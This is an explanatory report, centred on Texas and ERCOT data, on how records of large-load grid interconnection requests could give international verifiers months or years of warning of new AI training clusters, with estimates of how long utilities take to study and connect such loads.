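# How much warning large-load grid requests give of new AI clusters

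## Grid requests, AI clusters and what warning time means

A large-load request is a customer's application to an electric utility for an unusually large connection to the grid. Steel mills, chemical plants and companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence all file them. A data center company usually applies years before the power arrives, whereas crews can install AI chips and start running them in weeks or months. Someone who reads the records of these applications may therefore learn of a large AI project well before it can train a model. The amount of warning depends on when the record becomes available, how long the company waits for power and how fast it builds. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and waits and disclosure rules may differ elsewhere.

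### What an AI cluster is and how much power it draws

Training a large AI model means splitting one calculation across thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, which exchange results throughout. An AI cluster is a group of accelerators networked so that they can work on the same training run. The chips draw a lot of electricity, often for months, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the building's cooling system has to remove.

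Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s, Nvidia accelerators from 2022, draw about 130 MW. The figure follows from the power capacity of Nvidia's standard server, which Pilz and Heim give in *Compute at Scale* (2023) as 10.2 kW for eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. This covers only the servers and not their cooling, so a company with 100,000 H100s would need a connection somewhat larger than 130 MW.

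In 2023 Pilz and Heim thought that a data center of 10 to 100 MW could host a cluster for a major training run. The largest sites have since outgrown that range. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computation per watt each year, so a given amount of computation should need less power over time. A megawatt figure in a grid record therefore indicates a site's size reasonably well, but readers can't tell much from it about what the site can train unless they also know which chips will go in.

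### Who handles a request

A large-load grid request can involve a customer, a utility, a grid operator and regulators. The customer is the company that wants the power. It may be an AI developer, a cloud provider, or a property developer that plans to lease the site to one of them, in which case the applicant's name may not reveal a link to AI. The utility runs the local network and serves the customer. The grid operator runs the regional transmission system. ERCOT does this for most of Texas, and PJM for a region that stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast into the Midwest. A big new load can strain lines far from the site, so the utility cannot always decide on a request alone. State commissions regulate utilities' rates and terms of service, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission. Filings with regulators are one way a private application can become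 public.

The threshold for a large load differs by utility. In most of Texas it is 75 MW, which is the server load of about 59,000 H100s by the conversion above. A company could build a substantial cluster below that threshold without filing a large-load request.

Energization is the first delivery of grid power through the new or enlarged connection, and it often covers only part of the amount requested. If a customer asks for 500 MW and the utility energizes the first 100 MW, the customer can already run more than 75,000 H100s, before accounting for the power used for cooling. Full connection is therefore too late a date for a monitor to wait for.

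### Why anyone would watch grid records

Waiting for power is a large commercial problem for data center companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data center projects and found that the wait for power mattered more than energy costs or tax incentives. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also complains of "yearslong delays" from permits, transmission approvals and grid interconnection. These delays give outside observers more warning time, but observers cannot count on it because builders have a strong reason to find a way around the queue.

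States that have agreed to limits on AI, or are considering them, have the most obvious interest in early warning of new clusters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Each side would want to know whether the other had a large undeclared cluster. Daley argues that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

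Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want warning signs that are early enough to detect a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably be detected. One of their ten methods is energy monitoring, which can be passive, with a state obtaining another state's grid data through espionage, or active, with measuring devices placed on the grid. An analyst could then estimate how much computation a site performs from the energy it receives. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that these coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could mask a data center's consumption or put the data center inside a power plant. They do not estimate how much lead time the method would give. Because it relies on consumption, it gives no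 signal until a site begins to draw power, by which point most of the wait for a connection is over.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that five include power-consumption monitoring. They describe this monitoring as a search through utility records for a high load that stays steady around the clock. The utility would see a 10 MW load of this kind, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The search also needs the utility's cooperation and misses sites that generate their own power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists energy consumption among the things a verifier could check and mentions tamper-detecting power meters as a tool, but does not discuss grid records. Neither work gives a lead time.

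Power metering can be good at detecting AI training, but only once the training is under way, whereas a connection request exists before the cluster does. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a 2026 modeling study, a passive meter outside the operator's control detected large synchronous training runs. Over a day of observation, the best evasion strategy escaped detection in only 13% of runs.

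Two of the proposals come closer to this earlier stage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest using information about a state's electrical infrastructure to look for data centers missing from its declarations. They also note that states can observe each other's investments in power infrastructure without cooperation, and these investments come before the chips run. Their main concern is secrecy, because a detailed map of a power grid has military value. They therefore propose that the two sides combine the declared grid data and the verifier's own estimates in a secure computation that reveals only the answer. They warn that even then, a verifier could shape its inputs to learn more than the other side intended, and the inspected state could learn how much the verifier already knew. They don't estimate how many months of warning any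 of this would give.

Scher and Thiergart include "power grid analysis" among the tools of national intelligence, with surveillance of both existing grids and off-grid generation. They are fairly skeptical of it because a state could split a training run across many sites, for example 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data center. The objection is stronger for grid requests, because 6 MW is less than a tenth of the Texas threshold and would not trigger a large-load request there. Its importance depends on how well training works across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to tolerate the penalty, and give a 30% higher cost as an example of one it would accept. Grid requests are therefore best suited to finding big, concentrated clusters whose owners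 are in a commercial hurry, and are a weak tool against a state that is trying to hide.

Among these proposals, only a 2026 forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, explicitly mentions connection requests. It describes a system that would combine open-source data on AI infrastructure the way anti-money-laundering systems combine financial data, and it lists "grid connection requests" under energy. The author calls the idea very raw and says the suggested data sources came from GPT. The literature therefore gives a plausible reason to watch the grid, but no estimate of how much warning a request would give.

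### Defining warning time

Warning time is the interval between the day a monitor has good reason to suspect a cluster and the day the cluster starts its first large training run:

warning time = training start date − detection date

If training starts first, the result is negative and there was no warning.

The detection date is later than the request date, usually for two separate reasons:

detection date = request date + delay before the monitor can read the record + delay before the monitor recognizes it

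The first delay occurs because a utility may keep an application confidential for months before any trace of it appears in a public filing. The second occurs because a record can be hard to interpret even once it is available. It may show only the megawatts requested, a county and an unfamiliar company, and the project may never go ahead. Detection in this sense requires enough evidence to treat the record as a *probable* AI cluster, which is well short of proof.

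The training start date depends on three things that must all be in place:

training start date = the latest of (power available, building ready, chips installed and working)

"Power available" here means enough power for the run from any source, so it can come before the full grid connection and sometimes before any grid connection. The formula gives the earliest the run could start. If the company first uses the finished cluster for something else, the monitor gets some extra time.

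Companies build clusters while they wait for power, so adding the construction time to the wait overstates the lead time. In an invented example, a company files its request in month 0, the record becomes readable in month 6, and the monitor recognizes it in month 9. Construction starts in month 12, the building is ready in month 30, and the chips are in place by month 34. Power arrives in month 36 and training can start then, so the warning time is 27 months. Adding the 36-month wait to the 22 months of building and installation would put the start in month 58 and the warning time at 49 months.

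If power in the same case arrived in month 20 and nothing else changed, training would still have to wait for the chips in month 34, and the warning time would fall by only two months, to 25 months. In reality, a company that expected power in month 20 would also start building sooner, so the warning time would probably fall further. The three dates are not independent, so a monitor who changes one of them in an estimate should ask whether the others would change too.

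### Three kinds of monitor

The request date and the training start date are the same for every monitor, but the two delays between them vary, mostly with what the monitor is allowed to see.

A public-records monitor has only what anyone can obtain: regulatory filings, permits, company statements and commercial satellite images. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, already does this kind of monitoring. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes its open database, which uses permits and satellite imagery to track the location, power use and construction progress of very large AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites and a broader search would find more. The records can also mislead. The Federation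 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and the activity visible from above, and concluded that nobody should rely exclusively on official timelines, permits and company publications.

A monitor with treaty access could read the utility's files, including applications that the public cannot see. The closest precedent is nuclear inspection. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare their nuclear material and its location, inspectors check the declarations on site, and agreements called Additional Protocols extend inspection to certain non-nuclear facilities. Access to utility files would similarly extend inspection from the data center to the companies that supply it. It could shorten the first delay to days or weeks if the utility had to report each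 application promptly. The second delay would remain, since a utility may not know what its customer intends to compute. A government that controls its utilities could also withhold files from inspectors.

An intelligence monitor can obtain grid data covertly, without permission, as in the passive monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe, and combine them with intercepted communications or human sources that reveal who the customer is. In principle, it could learn of a project before the company files anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats national intelligence as one of the main layers of verification for checking that no hidden AI data centers exist, and gives satellite images and open-source information a supplementary role. However, the paper rates the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and notes that third parties find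 its results hard to verify. An international body would also lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state, unless its members shared what they knew.

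## Finding the first usable grid record and dating it

Warning time starts on the detection date, so a monitor needs to find the earliest record that it can both read and interpret. A large data center generates grid records over several years, but the early ones are mostly confidential. The records also vary from place to place, so a monitor that knows where to look in Texas may have to start again in Virginia. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) describes a fragmented American system in which utilities handle many requests themselves, often with ad hoc procedures, while a data center paired with a power plant may go through the grid operator's process for generators instead.

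### The records a project leaves

The table gives the usual order, although some projects skip a step or take two at once.

| Record | Who can read it | What it usually shows | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to the utility | The utility, or a monitor with treaty access | Customer, site, megawatts and requested date | Immediately |
| Grid operator's queue | The operator and the utility; in Texas, the public gets totals | In the Texas totals: region, size range and requested quarter | Weeks after the utility passes the request on |
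| Transmission planning papers | Usually anyone | County or substation, megawatts and requested date, but rarely the customer | Once the utility knows it needs new equipment |
| Regulatory docket | Anyone, apart from redactions | Contract terms or a line route, and sometimes the customer | Once the parties agree terms or the utility picks a route |
| Board vote at a public utility | Usually anyone | Often the customer and the megawatts | Shortly before the utility commits itself |
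| Approval to energize | The operator, the utility and the customer | The exact load and its start date | After construction |

The application is the most useful early record. According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), the customer tells the utility its peak demand and the date it wants power, and pays a fee. Since December 2025, the customer must also supply a preliminary load commissioning plan showing the steps by which the site will reach full demand. This plan is close to ideal for a monitor because it dates the first useful block of power as well as the full connection. The utility also learns the type of load, because changing it, for example from a data center to a hydrogen plant, can require a new study. A monitor with treaty access should ask for these files first.

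Once the utility has the information it needs, it notifies ERCOT, which gives the project a number and arranges a kickoff meeting. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the utility held the application before notifying ERCOT. Oncor (2025), a Texas transmission utility, told ERCOT that utilities do not typically pass on the date the customer asked for a study. ERCOT's public statistics therefore use the date the utility submitted the project. A monitor who mistakes this for the request date will underestimate how long customers wait.

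Transmission planning papers are often the first public record of an individual site. In PJM's region, utilities such as Dominion in Virginia present slides at open planning meetings when a customer needs a new substation. A typical slide gives the county, the expected load and the requested in-service date, and describes the customer only as a data center. A later slide describes the equipment the utility proposes to build. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, normally approves new lines through an annual plan. A utility that cannot wait for the plan can ask for an expedited project review, and MISO posts these requests. The request describes the equipment and may say little about who will use the power, but an urgent new substation in a rural county strongly suggests a large new customer.

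None of these papers appears at a fixed interval after the application. The utility first has to do enough engineering to know what it needs, which may take months. If the existing grid can serve the site, there may be no planning paper.

Regulatory dockets tend to appear later and contain more detail. A utility may need a state commission's approval for a special contract, a major line or a power plant, and has to explain why it needs them. In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas plants for a data center in Richland Parish, about a month before Meta announced that the site was its own. Contracts in the public docket often have the customer's name or the prices redacted. Some projects also have no docket of their own. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) lists 41 potential ways to speed up connections, without recommending any outright. One is standard tariffs for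 large loads, partly because these can settle in advance the disputes that regulators would otherwise have to investigate. A customer who signs up on standard terms may never need a special contract, which would leave the monitor without that record.

City-owned utilities, cooperatives and federal power agencies answer to boards whose agendas and minutes can name a customer, but the vote may come too late to give warning. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board, which votes on new loads above 100 MW, approved 150 MW for the AI developer xAI in Memphis in November 2024, after the cluster there had started training.

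Approval to energize is the most reliable grid record, but it gives the least warning. A new stand-alone load in Texas cannot draw power until ERCOT approves an energization request, a form on its *Large Load Integration* page. Developers can request approval once they have finished construction, and they rarely wait long after approval to start drawing power. In late 2025, less than 1% of the load in ERCOT's process had approval but was not yet running.

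### What ERCOT publishes

Texas has unusually good public data on large loads. Kahrl and Frick list queue transparency as a potential improvement and illustrate it with ERCOT's statistics, which suggests that public load queues are still uncommon. Grid operators do publish lists of new power plant projects, so a data center that brings its own generator may be easier to find through the generator's entry.

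ERCOT sorts large loads into five status categories. The figures below come from its April 2026 report, as given in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Status | Meaning | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No Studies Submitted | The utility has not sent ERCOT a finished study | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT Review | ERCOT is checking the utility's study | 93.7 GW |
| Planning Studies Approved | ERCOT has accepted the study; the April figure counts loads that had also met the rules on agreements and payments | 22 GW |
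| Approved to Energize but Not Operational | The site may draw power but ERCOT has not seen it operating | 3.2 GW |
| Observed Energized | The site has drawn power at some point | 5.9 GW |

The categories total 445.8 GW, and 72% of that is in "No Studies Submitted". This category includes developers who have only just applied and others who are waiting for a utility to finish a study. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) shows that megawatts ERCOT reviewed but did not approve also return to this category until someone finds a way to connect them. A project that has spent a year in the process can therefore appear in the same category as one that arrived last week.

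ERCOT's total lags behind the requests, though probably not by much. In its slides of March 13, 2026, ERCOT noted 137 new submissions, totaling about 140 GW by 2036, that it had not yet counted. By March 26 it was tracking about 410 GW, Vegas told a Texas Senate committee in *ERCOT Update* (2026). RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed the increase to a large number of requests from Oncor. ERCOT's processing therefore seems to add weeks, and any longer delay is likely to come earlier, at the utility. A sudden jump in the queue may also reflect one utility submitting many requests at once rather than a sudden rush of customers.

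The monthly totals reveal very little about any one project. Under ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Report* (2025), the rule that governs the publication, information about a load belongs to the customer and is confidential. ERCOT may publish totals by:

- region, utility and type of load
- size range and status
- the quarter in which the utility submitted the project and the quarter in which the customer wants power
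- whether the load shares a site with a generator

ERCOT should also publish a total for a load-type group only if the group has at least five customers, and it can merge or redact smaller groups. While ERCOT was drafting the rule, Google, which builds AI data centers, proposed changes to the wording on customer data. Oncor backed the changes because they strengthened confidentiality.

A public-records monitor can learn from these totals that several data centers in a large part of Texas have requested power for, say, early 2028, but not where they are or who is behind them. ERCOT's queue by itself therefore never gives the monitor a detection date for a particular cluster. It's more useful for checking the monitor's list, because if ERCOT counts far more data center requests in a region than the monitor has found by other means, the list is incomplete.

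ERCOT has more detail, but shares it with the parties involved. It plans to send utilities periodic status reports and to open a portal where customers can look up their own projects. When ERCOT sorted applicants for its new joint study in September 2026, it sent the results to utilities, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026).

The monthly totals don't include ownership, but a state audit could fill that gap. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to verify data center projects, including their ownership, expected power use and on-site generation. The resulting survey is to cover more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026), and ERCOT aims to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026). The audit will help a public monitor only if Texas publishes the answers project by project. Even if they stay unpublished, it shows that a government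 can collect this information from hundreds of sites within months.

### Which projects fall below the threshold

ERCOT's process covers sites of 75 MW or more. It also covered loads of 20 MW or more that shared a site with a generator until new rules dropped this lower threshold in December 2025, so a cluster of about 16,000 H100s beside a power plant would no longer enter the process. The new rules also removed a limit that had restricted the process to customers who wanted power within two years. Large projects with distant start dates should now enter the queue earlier, giving monitors more warning.

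The process can miss smaller expansions. An existing site goes through it if it adds 75 MW or more, or if it changes its grid connection in certain ways. A company that already has a data center could add a smaller block of servers without reaching the 75 MW threshold. Sites with no grid connection also generally fall outside the process, as ERCOT (2026) acknowledges.

Because thresholds differ, a monitor can't compare counts across regions without checking what each count includes. A regional total might look low only because the utility uses a higher threshold.

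### Why 2% energized is not a completion rate

Abbott gave the latest total for ERCOT's queue, about 474 GW, on August 3, 2026. About 90% of that was for data centers, and the total was more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Nobody expects customers to build all of it, but how much they will build is much harder to say.

On November 18, 2025, ERCOT had observed 5,302 MW of large loads energized, about 2% of the load in its process. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the queue at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. The net increase of 163 GW means that at least 72% of the queue was less than a year old. Very few of these customers could have had power yet, so the 2% figure doesn't imply that the other 98% of requests fail. Most hadn't asked for power to start by then either. When the queue had just passed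 200 GW, most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*.

The energized share of the queue can fall while more data centers come online. Between November 2025 and April 2026, energized load rose from 5.3 GW to 5.9 GW, but its share of the queue dropped from about 2% to 1.3% because new requests made the queue grow faster.

ERCOT also measures energized load by the highest consumption it has observed at each site, so a data center with approval for 500 MW that has never drawn more than 100 MW counts as 100 MW. Customers who cancel leave the queue, as some did in February and March 2026, so the total omits many of the failures that a completion rate should include. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a third-party site that turns ERCOT's slides into a dataset, gives the operating share as 0.9%, but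 it uses the 3,883 MW peak for a single month, which is lower than the all-time peaks behind ERCOT's energized category.

A true completion rate is the share of all requests from one period that have received power, counted after their requested dates have passed. In 2026, ERCOT considered using a similar measure, a historical "realization rate" for computing loads that it had expected to energize by a certain date. It decided instead to plan around the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, the joint study of many large loads that Texas regulators approved in June. The completion rate for recent Texas requests is unknown, so a monitor can't use 2% as either an estimate or a lower bound for the probability that a new request will receive power.

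### Telling AI clusters from everything else

A monitor who reads a request has to judge whether the customer will build anything and whether it will be an AI cluster. The load type helps a little. In late 2025, data centers made up 72.9% of the Texas queue, cryptocurrency mines 8.8%, and sites combining the two 1.2%, with hydrogen plants and industry making up the rest (Wang 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). By August 2026 the data center share had grown to about 90%. A monitor in Texas can now assume an unlabeled request is for a data center and usually be right, but the same assumption would be a poor guess in a region with more factories.

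A "data center" might be used to train AI models, answer users' questions with models trained elsewhere, or run ordinary cloud services. Size helps narrow the possibilities, since few ordinary facilities need a gigawatt. But the ERCOT queue already had 80 projects larger than that when its total had just passed 200 GW, and a property developer may not know who its tenant will be. Customers can also change their plans, as the rule about switching load types implies.

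Speculative requests are the bigger problem. A developer with an option on some land can apply before it has a tenant or the money to build, hoping to sell the site once it has power. Companies also apply to several utilities for one project and go ahead wherever they get power first.

If a company files five duplicate requests for one cluster, four of the five sites are false alarms, but the company does intend to build, which isn't true of projects that never had a customer. The earliest request is therefore good evidence that a cluster is coming but poor evidence of where. That may be enough for a monitor who wants to ask the company or its government for an explanation, but not for one who wants to inspect the site.

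Outside evidence, such as the permits and satellite images that Epoch AI uses, can help a monitor identify which requests are serious. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for facilities above 10 MW, well below the Texas threshold. But the images are most useful once a crew is on site, because a monitor can't judge a recent application from a picture of an empty field.

### What deposits and signed agreements add

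Utilities and regulators have the same difficulty as monitors, because they don't want to build lines for customers who never arrive. They make customers prove that they are serious, and a monitor can use the same tests.

The clearest example is Texas, where Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, required the utility commission to set connection standards for large loads. The commission's March 2026 proposal would require site control, disclosures, and financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, 20% of it refundable at the first stage. American Electric Power's Texas utility already lists similar conditions. Customers must show site control and financial capability, fund construction up front, pay for ERCOT's study, and disclose their planned generation and any overlapping requests.

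Each condition removes a different kind of false alarm. Requiring site control rules out developers who haven't secured a site, and requiring them to put up money discourages those with no tenant. A duplicate-disclosure rule identifies customers who have requested power for the same project in more than one place, if they answer truthfully and the monitor can see the answer. Applicants for Batch Zero have to swear that their forms are accurate, which should make false answers less common.

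Posting security is only weak evidence that a data center will be built. A 100 MW site would have to post $5 million, while the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay at a site of that size would cost over a hundred times as much. A company that badly wants power will post the security readily, and a well-funded speculator might also think it worth posting for a place in line. American Electric Power reported 41 GW of contracted additions in Texas through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6, 88% of it for data centers. That is more than two-fifths of the state's record demand and nearly twice the 22 GW that ERCOT had in its agreements-and-payments category for its whole region at about the same time. Organizations evidently define "contracted" differently, so a monitor should find out which conditions a project has met before relying on the word.

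Signed agreements are still much better evidence than applications. To reach ERCOT's agreements-and-payments stage, a project normally needs completed studies, all necessary contracts, security or payment for the connection equipment, and a notice telling the utility to start building it. In April 2026, about 437 GW of load had not yet been approved to energize, and only 22 GW of it had reached this stage, so a monitor who waited for this stage would have had about 5% as many megawatts to investigate.

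Waiting for a signed agreement shortens a monitor's warning by the whole study period and perhaps another six or seven months. The utility has to finish its studies first, and once ERCOT approves them, the customer has up to 180 days to sign and pay. If the customer misses that deadline, ERCOT may start to cancel the project, but the utility gets another 30 days to explain.

In the earlier invented example, the monitor recognized the project in month 9 and training started in month 36, which gave 27 months of warning. Suppose ERCOT approves the studies in month 15 and the customer takes the full 180 days to sign the agreement. A monitor who waits for the extra confidence of a signed agreement, and can see it the day it is signed, detects the project in month 21 and has 15 months of warning, a year less. If the agreement stays confidential until a docket or a planning paper mentions it, the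 warning is even shorter.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the monitor does with a detection. Adding a site to a private watchlist takes little effort, so the monitor can do it at the application stage, even though most of the projects may never be built. But if it repeatedly accused another state of hiding clusters at sites where nothing had been built, it would soon lose its credibility. It makes sense to keep two dates for each project: the day it first looked worth watching and the day the evidence made an AI cluster probable. The second is the detection date, but the first determines how soon the monitor can reach it, because the monitor can start checking land records, company names and satellite images long before the customer signs anything.

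## Estimating the time from request to energization

Once a monitor has dated a request, it has to estimate when the site will first have enough power to train a model. The best-known figures are several years. Industry articles cite JLL, a property company, for a US average wait of about four years. In a 2025 survey, 44% of respondents said they had received quotes of more than four years. Dominion warned in 2024 that customers who wanted more than 100 MW might wait up to seven years. A monitor that knows nothing else about a site can start from these numbers, but the wait depends mostly on what the utility has to build, which varies a lot. A site next to a substation with spare capacity might have power within months.

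### From application to approval

An ordinary request is for firm service, which lets the customer draw power from the grid at all hours except in emergencies. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, an overview from the American energy nonprofit RMI, describes six steps before construction: an inquiry, a formal request, three studies and an agreement. These steps apply to loads above roughly 20 MW, which generally connect to the transmission system rather than to local distribution lines.

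Each of the three studies is more detailed than the last. The feasibility study gives the customer a rough cost and date, based on engineers' judgment. In the system impact study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate difficult conditions, such as the summer and winter peaks. If the load would breach reliability standards, they work out which lines, transformers or other equipment would fix the problem. In the facilities study, they design that equipment in enough detail to build it, and produce a firmer cost and schedule. The system impact study is the most useful to a monitor, because it establishes whether the site needs major construction.

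The table follows a request through the Texas process, using the time limits that ERCOT set out in December 2025 and a later change to the time for signing.

| Stage | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Application and scoping | The customer gives its site, megawatts and dates, and the utility and ERCOT agree which studies to run | Varies by utility |
| Studies | The utility models the load and identifies upgrades | Varies with the load's size, complexity and location |
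| ERCOT's review | ERCOT checks a draft report and then a final one | 10 business days each, plus up to 20 more for the draft |
| Agreement | The customer signs, posts security and tells the utility to build | Up to 180 days, or 30 days in the 2026 joint study |
| Construction | The utility and the customer order equipment, get permits and build | Months to years |
| Testing and approval to energize | ERCOT checks the site's metering and its effect on grid stability | Depends partly on an assessment that ERCOT runs quarterly |

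If ERCOT uses its full extension, the two reviews take 40 business days, or eight weeks. Adding 180 days for the agreement gives about eight months. In a four-year wait, that leaves more than three years for everything else, mainly the utility's studies and construction. So although ERCOT's deadlines are the easiest part of the estimate to look up, they are among the least important. The elapsed time can also exceed them, because the utility needs time to revise its draft and may be slow to answer ERCOT's questions.

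Kahrl and Frick say the studies are generally the slowest part of the interconnection process. They appear to mean the steps up to the agreement, so this doesn't imply that a study takes longer than building a transmission line. Some utilities publish expected study and construction times, but Kahrl and Frick found little public information on how long either stage has actually taken. A monitor with access to utility files could find this out fairly easily by comparing the application, agreement and energization dates of past projects.

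The last stage is getting permission to energize, which can also delay a site even after its building and substation are finished. Data centers tend to disconnect from the grid during brief voltage disturbances, and the sudden loss of a very large load can destabilize the system. ERCOT therefore simulates these disturbances before it lets a data center energize. If the simulation shows a serious problem, the site may start only once ERCOT has the tools to curtail it.

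### Overlapping stages and repeated studies

Adding up the longest possible duration of every stage would overstate the wait, because the stages overlap. Once the customer has signed, it can build its own electrical equipment while the utility works on the connection and the wider grid. Some specialized studies can also continue during other steps, as long as the utility finishes them before energization. But ERCOT notes that utilities generally don't start building until they have a signed agreement, security and a notice to proceed. The studies and the construction therefore mostly happen one after the other, which gives a simple formula:

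energization date = agreement date + the longest of (customer's equipment, connection to the grid, network upgrades) + testing and approval

Early purchasing is the main way to shorten the middle term. Suppose a transformer takes a hypothetical 30 months to arrive. If the utility orders it a year before the customer signs the agreement, it arrives 18 months after signing. The site gains the full year only if nothing else takes longer than 18 months. Kahrl and Frick list advance procurement as a potential way to speed up connections, along with letting customers build the connection facilities themselves. Thomas and Matevosyan also want customers to have the building option as standard, provided they follow the utility's construction standards.

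Repeated studies have the opposite effect. Suppose a utility is studying data center B when data center A, a few miles away, signs its agreement and pays its security. The utility must then assume A will be built, and A may take the spare capacity that B's study relied on. Many Texas requests are for 1 GW or more, so including or omitting one neighbor can change the result completely. ERCOT describes restudies as "often unavoidable" for this reason.

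In December 2025 ERCOT tightened the rules for when one project must be included in another's study. Previously, a stand-alone load was included once ERCOT had approved its steady-state studies and the customer had signed an agreement. Now it needs a complete set of studies and must also meet the conditions on security and construction. This should keep more speculative projects out of nearby projects' studies, but a serious project can still qualify while a nearby project's study is under way.

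A customer may also cause a restudy by changing its connection point or type of load, or by moving its start date much earlier. If a customer still isn't ready to energize a year after the date in its study, the utility has to tell ERCOT whether to repeat any of the work. A monitor that sees one of these changes should push back its estimated energization date, even if the company still advertises the original one.

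### The 2026 change to joint studies in Texas

Studying projects one at a time worked poorly once hundreds of them arrived. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), which sets out the rules for the Batch Zero joint study, says the old process caused repeated restudies, a growing backlog and longer waits. Under the new approach, ERCOT studies many loads together and divides the available transmission capacity among them.

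ERCOT sorts projects into three groups. Those with valid studies and firm enough commitments keep their existing results. A second group enters the joint study, and the rest wait for a later batch. To enter the joint study, a project needed qualifying earlier study work by July 10, 2026. Its utility then had until July 24 to confirm that the customer had rights to the land, had posted security and had made the required disclosures. ERCOT was to tell each customer by April 9, 2027 how many megawatts it could have in each of six years. The customer would then have 30 days to sign an agreement. ERCOT would refine the list of grid upgrades and submit its final report by June 1, 2027.

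Projects in the second group had to give a first energization date of January 1, 2028 or later, more than 17 months after the July deadlines. They had already spent time on earlier studies, so a developer who applied in July 2025 would wait at least two and a half years for its first power. Developers who missed the cutoff will probably wait longer, since ERCOT had not yet submitted the rules for later batches in June 2026.

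Even this schedule has slipped. Governor Abbott's August 2026 call for a moratorium on new data center connections interrupted the sorting of about 300 data centers. Utility Dive reported that month that ERCOT had told regulators it would miss the April 2027 deadline and didn't yet know the new one. ERCOT must finish its audit of data center projects, due on December 10, before the study can continue and connections can resume. An analyst quoted in the same report thought the Texas legislative session might cause further delay.

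The joint study makes a monitor's work easier because hundreds of projects now follow a single published calendar, but one political decision can make the monitor wrong about all of them. Under the final connection standards, customers may also be able to fall further behind without losing their place. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission extended the deadlines for energization milestones in September and dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March. An approved project in Texas may therefore be further from receiving power than its status suggests.

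### What usually sets the total

The shortest waits are at sites where the existing grid has room. The utility still has to build the customer's own connection, typically a short line with breakers and transformers, but doesn't have to reinforce anything else. RMI estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years, and only a site like this has much chance of reaching the lower end. The size of the security that the customer posts is one clue to whether a site has room. For projects that keep their existing results in Batch Zero, the requirement can be zero if the studies show that the load needs no grid upgrades. If the utility has the studies and a cost estimate, it generally bases the security on that estimate. A monitor who can read the terms could treat a zero requirement as a sign that power may arrive quickly.

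Where the grid has spare capacity, the delivery of transformers and breakers may determine the energization date. Almost every large connection needs them, so a shortage delays even the easy sites. RMI lists supply chains among the factors that determine construction time. The signing date is a poor guide to delivery because the utility may already have the equipment in storage or may still be waiting for a place in a factory's schedule. Adding the manufacturer's quoted delivery time to the order date gives a better estimate. Adding a national average delivery time for transformers to a quoted energization date would probably count the wait twice, since the utility has probably already included it.

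New transmission lines take longer. They may need permits and a route before work can start, and on a congested grid the weak point may be far from the data center. When modeling certain projects in Batch Zero, ERCOT assumes that a grid improvement needed by a load will enter service in 2034 if the improvement is missing from the latest list of planned projects. The date is a placeholder, not a forecast, and the utility can supply a better estimate if ERCOT asks for one. But the assumption shows that ERCOT doesn't expect to rely on unscheduled equipment in the next few years.

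A customer can also have all the wires it needs but not enough generation to supply it. The connection studies that RMI describes don't check whether there are enough power plants to serve the new load, which utilities and electricity markets handle separately. For some sites, such as Meta's in Louisiana, the utility asks to build new plants, and the data center may not be able to run at full size until they are finished. The monitor therefore has to track the plants as well as the data center's connection.

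Otherwise, waits for power plants do not belong in the estimate. Articles about data centers often cite a five-year median from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but it measures how long power plants took to join the grid. Plants supply electricity and data centers consume it, so engineers study different risks. Plants joining the interstate grid also follow standard federal procedures, but federal regulators had not created any for large customers by June 2026, according to Kahrl and Frick. The median is easy to misapply because Kahrl and Frick wrote their review of customer connections for the same laboratory, but they did not find an equivalent median for customers.

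### Comparing the published waits

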